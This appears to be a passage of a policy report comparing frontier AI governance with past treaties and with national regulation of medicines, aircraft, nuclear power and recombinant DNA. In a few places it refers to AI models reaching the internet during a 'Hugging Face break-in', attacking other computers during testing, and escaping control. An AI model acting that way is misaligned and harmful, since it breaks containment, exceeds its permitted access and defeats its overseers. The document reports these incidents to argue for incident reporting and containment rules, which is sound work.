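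The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone means to use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has discovered yet. Its lists of chemicals only determine where the inspection rules apply. An AI treaty could similarly define what it prohibits by the danger, and use a compute threshold only to decide which developers to inspect. If better training methods made the threshold obsolete, inspectors would miss some models, but the ban would still cover them.

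### Civil aviation

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and a first convention on air navigation took effect in 1922. Governments signed the main treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, in Chicago in 1944, and it came into force in April 1947. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization to write common standards.

The Chicago Convention on civil aviation recognises that every country has complete control of its own airspace. An airline therefore needs other governments' permission to fly abroad, and every government can offer access to its own airspace in return. The negotiators also avoided the hardest subject by excluding military, customs and police aircraft.

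Under the Chicago Convention, each country certifies the aircraft on its own register. Other members must accept the certificate if the requirements behind it meet the international minimum (Article 33; FCDO, 1953). A country that can't meet a standard must immediately notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which then tells the other members. An aircraft that falls short can't fly abroad without permission from the countries it enters. ICAO has no power under the treaty to fine anyone, but losing access to foreign airports is a heavy penalty for an airline.

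This system has worked much less well against armed forces. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The next year, members agreed to add an explicit rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, but it didn't take effect until 1998, when enough of them had ratified it.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed applying aviation's approach to AI. An international body would certify countries whose AI regulation met a common standard, and members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. This would give governments without a frontier developer some influence, because they control access to customers.

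But a government can turn back an aeroplane more easily than it can block a model that people reach over the internet, and refusing the best models would hurt its own businesses. Controlling access to customers also doesn't help with a model that never leaves its developer's computers, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. An army and a bank can use the same model, whereas an airliner and a bomber are different machines. According to UN Today, the comparison is also limited because aviation developed over decades, while frontier AI may allow only a few years.

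### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use as refrigerants after General Motors found in 1929 that they transferred heat well, according to the OECD. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Industry fought back, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

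The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed governments to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs, because they could not agree on specific controls, according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer*. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It took effect in January 1989, 15 years after the 1974 warning about CFCs and about 60 years after the chemicals came into use.

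Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stresses that the science was still uncertain when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Computer models had given contradictory predictions, and proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole came only in March 1988. But the negotiators agreed that if the theory was right, the damage would be global, deadly and only decades away.

Substitutes also made agreement much easier. In 1980 DuPont, which had about a quarter of the CFC market, patented a way to make the leading alternative, according to Dialogue Earth. A team of experts estimated in 1987 that substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs. CFCs sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, so substitutes would cost roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram, a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

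*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) began with modest controls, which members tightened repeatedly. In its amended form, it required richer countries to stop consuming the main CFCs by 1996, apart from essential uses. Countries that stayed out could not sell CFCs to members, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the phase-out.

Members report their production and trade, and scientists can check the total by measuring the air. Scientists detected the best-known breach this way, after emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 rose unexpectedly from 2013. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used measurements from South Korea and Japan to show that emissions from eastern China were about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 and fell to about 5,000 by 2019. They concluded that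 someone there had made the chemical after the ban, and that action by Chinese industry and government may have helped stop it.

The first binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals came only 30 months after the Vienna framework, which is encouraging for Singapore's idea of a framework convention on AI. But a framework leads to binding limits only if governments want them. Garekar likens Singapore's idea to the UN's climate convention, a less promising precedent. Governments agreed on that convention in 1992, but the first binding cuts didn't take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified them.

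### Which features frontier AI shares

The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Civil aviation | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Yes | Some | No | Some | No | Yes for training, no for copying |
| Ease of seeing a breach | Good for large sites, poor for hidden ones | Moderate | Poor | Good | Good | Good for large data centres, poor for what happens inside |
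| Number of producers | Few | Many | Many | Few aircraft makers | Few large ones | Few |
| Available substitutes | Few | Other weapons | Other weapons | Few | Yes, at modest cost | For some uses |
| Military value | Very high | Low for major powers | Low for major powers | Military aircraft excluded | Low | High |
| Civilian benefit | High, from nuclear power | High, from the same chemicals | High, from the same research | Very high | High, but substitutes could provide it | Very high |
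| Shared picture of the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, by 1987 | No |

The scarcity of advanced chips and the small number of developers are the features of frontier AI that would most help a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Excludable means that suppliers can refuse to sell it, so treaty members could deny advanced chips to non-members, much as members of the ozone and chemical treaties restrict trade with non-members. The United States already restricts chip sales to China. It could offer to relax those restrictions if China joined a treaty, but it would then give up an advantage it values.

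Military value is the feature of frontier AI that most hinders a treaty. The chemical and ozone treaties required major powers to give up only things they could do without, and the aviation treaty did not restrict their air forces. The Oxford study of international AI governance found no clear exception to this pattern.

The lack of a clear, shared picture of the harm is also a serious problem, but it could be resolved sooner. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 without waiting for proof of the harm, and AI experts could agree on what loss of control would look like before they agree on how likely it is. The new UN scientific panel could help them do so, as international assessments did for ozone.

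The availability of substitutes may also change. Nothing can replace frontier models the way other chemicals replaced CFCs, but a safer frontier model that cost slightly more would serve much the same purpose. Technical research that makes safety cheaper could therefore help a treaty as much as diplomacy does.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, of the British think tank Chatham House, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model won't work for AI. Inspectors can define, track and measure uranium and plutonium, whereas AI is a general technology made largely of software. A thief could also copy a stolen model onto a thousand computers within a day, which is impossible with plutonium. Experts understood early on what a nuclear weapon would do, but they still disagree about the most extreme dangers of AI.

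Mauricio Baker, who studied three types of nuclear agreement, defended a narrower comparison the same year. He concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would first need ways to examine chips without exposing the secrets on them, and at least a partial inspection system to build on.

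The two positions are compatible. Afina and Lewis are more convincing about finished models, and Baker is more convincing about the making of new ones. The nuclear comparison therefore supports inspecting chips and data centres, but gives little reason to think an agency could track models after their release. Baker's argument shows only that inspection might be technically possible, and in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree for reasons that had little to do with inspection methods.

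The treaty on reporting accidents may be a better nuclear precedent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced the accident only after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. By September governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and it took effect in October. Governments acted only after a disaster, but they agreed quickly, partly because reporting an accident doesn't require a country to give up any capability. A Just Security article proposes that countries commit to exchanging data on AI incidents within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border.

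### Whether AI is unusually late

| Technology | Counting from | First binding rule after that | Main treaty in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | First use, 1945 | Partial test ban, 1963: 18 years | 1970: 25 years |
| Chemical weapons | First large-scale use, 1915 | Ban on use, 1928: 13 years | 1997: 82 years |
| Biological weapons | First modern use, 1915 | Ban on use, 1928: 13 years | 1975: 60 years |
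| Civil aviation | First powered flight, 1903 | First convention, 1922: 19 years | 1947: 44 years |
| CFCs | Use as refrigerants, 1929 | Montreal Protocol, 1989: 60 years | The same |
| Frontier AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | None after 4 years | None |

By this count, frontier AI is not late, because none of the other technologies had a binding international rule within four years. A recent starting date is fairer because the risks that a frontier treaty would address come from recent models. Counting from the first neural networks in the 1950s would give AI about 70 years.

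The delay between a new technology and a treaty on it has sometimes been far too long, so it isn't much comfort that AI governance is no later than usual. Five countries had nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and the world's stockpile kept growing, reaching about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

The case for urgency therefore depends on how fast AI is changing, which needs its own evidence. UN Today suggested in July 2026 that freely available equivalents of the most capable models might be less than a year away. If that is right, a treaty that relies on a few companies keeping control of their models has very little time to take effect. The Montreal Protocol, a fast treaty by most standards, took more than 15 months from signature to entry into force. If the free equivalents are instead three years away, a treaty that took as long as the Montreal Protocol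 could still take effect in time, provided governments started soon.

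## Comparison with national regulation of medicines, aircraft, nuclear power and genetic engineering

Governments regulated many dangerous products at home without waiting for a treaty. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new medicine, put a new type of airliner into service or start up a nuclear reactor until a federal agency approves it. No similar law covers frontier models, so critics who say AI faces fewer rules than other dangerous products are right about approval. But companies sold medicines for generations before anyone had to test them, and regulators often began approving products long before they had a good measure of safety.

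### Medicines: who has to prove what

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The S.E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. It tested only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

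The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had read "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, which recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

A stronger bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II* of the FDA's history. Congress passed it after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Companies now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

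That deadline nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. Frances Kelsey, who handled the application, was one of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). She kept asking for better evidence because she thought the manufacturer had not shown thalidomide to be safe, though she did not necessarily think it was dangerous. Meanwhile, thousands of children abroad were born with missing or shortened limbs. The manufacturer had given the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links it to 17 affected births in the United States.

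Congress unanimously passed a stricter law in 1962. The burden of proof had moved in stages:

- Before 1938, the government had to find a legal fault in a drug that was already on sale.
- From 1938, the company had to provide evidence of safety, but the government had to object in time.
- From 1962, the company had to prove that the drug was safe and that it worked, and could not sell it until the FDA agreed.

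The 1962 law also made companies report serious side effects and let the FDA inspect factories regularly.

OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law includes a deadline rule like the one in the 1938 US drug law, but would not give the regulator the power to refuse approval. The drug regulator had only eleven reviewers, so the drug law's deadline rule depended heavily on one stubborn official.

### What drug approval costs

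Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 law, Peltzman built a model in which companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market, and it predicted about 41 a year after 1962. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law and estimated that its net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

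But other things had changed too. Scientists may have used up the easier discoveries, better toxicology had made testing more expensive, and the thalidomide disaster had made doctors and companies more cautious. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They attributed the extra American decline to the law, which they estimated had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 2.3.

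This is good evidence that requiring proof of effectiveness slowed drug development, though by less than Peltzman thought. It doesn't settle whether the law was worth it, because Peltzman's article leaves out the law's effects on safety, and a count of new drugs doesn't show how many lives the missing ones would have saved. Defenders of the 1962 law also can't credit it with keeping thalidomide off the market, because Kelsey had already done that under the old law.

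Some of the delay came from a lack of staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to speed up reviews. The median review took 26.6 months before that law and 9.9 months after another reform in 2012 (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024, *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*). Congress had also created faster routes to approval, some of which did not require a drug to be better than existing treatments, so greater efficiency does not explain all of the improvement.

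The right level of caution also depends on what alternatives are available. Drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated that the best figure would be 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, when patients have no other treatment, but 1.2% for prostate cancer. An AI regulator could similarly set one standard for giving a model to a few hospital security teams and a stricter one for releasing it to everyone.

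Even a fast drug review would be very slow for AI. If a 9.9-month review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had started on 9 July 2026, the planned launch date, it would have ended in May 2027. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026.

### Aircraft: certificates, crashes and near misses

The US government began certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, which much of the young industry supported because it wanted the public to trust flying. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

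To get a new aircraft design approved, a manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which requirements apply. It then shows through analysis, laboratory work and test flights that the aircraft meets them. The process often takes five to nine years. By the 1980s, FAA guidance put the acceptable chance of a failure that would destroy an airliner at about one in a billion per flight hour.

Aircraft engineers can't fly a prototype for a billion hours, so they calculate the risk of disaster from the failure rates of its parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors will both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion, so a design in which only a double failure causes disaster is much safer. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for their safeguards, and the safeguards may not be independent, because one prompt might get past both a model's training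 and a separate filter.

When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticise the FAA as well as airlines and manufacturers. It can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone, and its conclusions about the cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages. No US agency had the job of investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI investigated its own models, and the nonprofit METR published separate findings.

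Airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began collecting confidential reports from pilots and others. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

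AI engineers could use a system like the one for airline crews to report a failed containment test to a body with no power to punish their employer. Keeping them anonymous would be harder, because there are thousands of airline crews but only a handful of frontier developers. Other developers would still find a report that everyone could trace more useful than no report.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, one faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that Boeing lost billions of dollars.

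The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX certification work on its behalf. Congressional investigators called this "conflicted representation", because the employees worked for Boeing while representing the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the investigators' other main findings as production pressure, faulty technical assumptions, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator. The Democratic majority also blamed "regulatory capture" in its report, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

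Delegating safety checks to manufacturers has a much better record than the 737 MAX crashes suggest. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, and the FAA relied on manufacturers' engineers throughout. A regulator can't employ enough experts to repeat every test, but it needs enough to spot doubtful assumptions, such as Boeing's belief that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure. It also needs access to results that the company would prefer to hide.

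Frontier AI regulation relies on developers even more than aviation regulation relies on manufacturers. Boeing's employees checked the aircraft against requirements that the FAA had written, whereas a frontier AI developer in California writes its own requirements and runs its own tests.

Boeing also had a reason to present the MAX as a small change. It certified the aircraft as a new version of a 1967 design and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Under the EU Code of Practice, AI developers have a similar incentive to present a new model as a small change, because they can avoid outside evaluation if it is similar to one already considered safe.

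### Nuclear power: a licence before the accident

Congress passed a licensing law for nuclear power without waiting for a disaster. The 1954 law let private companies own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them. The commission also had to promote nuclear power, and critics doubted that it could do both. In 1974 Congress gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a milder version of the same problem because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry.

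A reactor operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many less serious events. Inspectors based at each plant can check conditions themselves, and the commission can shut a reactor down.

These arrangements improved after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant and operators had made a similar mistake, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not learned of the incident.

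The cost of building American reactors rose several times over between the late 1960s and the 1980s. Critics blame regulators, who kept changing the requirements during construction, so workers had to redo finished parts. They add that utilities often burned coal instead, and that air pollution from coal kills far more people than nuclear power does.

Regulation only partly explains why orders for new reactors fell and construction costs rose. Orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision accounted for most of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules probably caused some of those indirect costs, but so did poor management and low productivity.

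The newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, got their licences in 2012 after about four years of review. Construction finished in 2023 and 2024, billions of dollars over budget. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that its construction costs had fallen over time. This suggests that frequent rule changes do more damage than licensing itself. An AI regulator could limit the damage by applying most new requirements to a developer's next model instead of one already in training.

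### Recombinant DNA: a pause that scientists chose

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Scientists apparently did so, although nobody had been hurt.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. These prohibited some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities.

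The NIH could enforce the guidelines by cutting off funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval, and later lost some of his federal grants. Reporting worked less well. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, the NIH found that researchers using the same type of virus had properly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

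The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered bills to cover them in 1977 but passed none, and many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. That year, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone within its limits.

Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government would have little influence over them by threatening to withdraw research grants. It could attach conditions to its contracts, but Anthropic kept its other customers after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in 2026. A voluntary pause is also harder to arrange. The biologists who paused their research gave up a few months of publications, but a frontier developer could lose its place in a very expensive race. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems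 for at least six months, and no leading developer announced that it would.

Asilomar is more useful as an example of how to set rules under uncertainty. Nobody could calculate the risk of the experiments in 1976, so the NIH started with strict precautions and relaxed them from 1978 as evidence of safety accumulated. A legislature could copy that approach for AI but would have to bind companies by statute.

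### What carries over to frontier AI

| | Medicines | Aircraft | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the rules | Deaths and birth defects | Crashes, and industry's wish for public trust | Private ownership of reactors | Scientists' warning | Warnings, then incidents |
| Approval first | Yes | Yes | Yes | For riskier experiments | No |
| Main reports | Serious side effects | Accidents, and near misses in confidence | Emergencies and many lesser events | Accidents and violations | A few serious incidents; more in the EU |
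| Strongest sanction | No sale | No flight | Shutdown | Loss of funding | Recall in the EU, fines in US states |

Disasters often helped laws pass, but in 1938 and 1962 Congress already had a bill to work from. The crash in Virginia and the meltdown in Pennsylvania both followed a warning that had not reached the people who needed it. Several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet. These cases are a strong argument for requiring developers to report near misses, even if people disagree about how to measure a model's safety.

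Congress required licences for nuclear reactors in 1954, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not adopt numerical goals for the risk to people living nearby until 1986. The lack of an agreed AI safety test is therefore not a decisive reason to delay regulation. But the early regulators had better tests available. A few simple animal tests would have shown that Massengill's product was lethal, while no comparable test can show that a model will not escape control.

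Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, set out what makes drug approval workable. The regulator can identify the product and the company, observe the tests, and measure most of the likely harms. With few developers and conspicuous training runs, frontier AI meets some of these conditions. It fits others badly:

- A drug is the same molecule in every pharmacy, but a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval.
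- An unapproved drug can usually sit safely on a shelf, whereas a thief can copy an unreleased model or the model itself can attack other computers during testing.
- Doctors know which organs a drug is likely to harm, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list every danger.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse, because nobody can collect published weights the way inspectors collected Massengill's bottles.

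Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems make approval impossible. They point out that companies have an incentive to cooperate with the FDA because they will need its approval for their next drug. Frontier developers release models much more often, so an AI regulator with a veto could have more influence over them. Companies are less reliable about keeping their promises after approval. By 2013, they had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies on drugs approved in 2008.

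### The proposals for an FDA or FAA for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's proposal for an FAA-style power to block dangerous models. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected. A private tester would need strong protection against conflicts of interest like those at Boeing, especially if developers chose and paid it.

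Amodei thinks the most powerful systems might later need controls closer to those on nuclear materials. He also complains that drug approval, which typically takes seven to eight years including trials, is too slow for medicines developed with AI. He wants more regulation of AI and less of its products because, he says, AI poses new dangers but could make medicines safer and more predictable. These positions are consistent, but they depend on his forecasts, and his company would benefit if those forecasts were right. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance.

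Critics on the right expect a government approval requirement to hold back AI, as they think it held back drugs. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that the FDA had delayed or blocked promising medicines. Lyons's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) predicted that vetting would improve security little and harm competition significantly. The studies of the 1962 drug law support their concern about the harm approval can do. Those studies are much less useful for judging the effect on security, because a dangerous model can harm people who never used it, whereas an ineffective drug mostly harms the people who take it.

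Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, also considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but finds the administration's informal control over releases worse in some ways because it lacks the published reasons and appeals that a statute would require. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects instead that government testing is not independent of the industry, and calls for researchers outside the industry to examine harms such as loss of privacy as well.

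Any of these regimes would also run into the problem Khan described, that there are no agreed tests. For weapons and hacking, testers can at least try to measure how much a model helps an attacker, so an approval rule could start with those risks. For loss of control, a regulator would have to begin as the NIH did in 1976, by requiring containment during testing and relaxing the requirement only as evidence came in.
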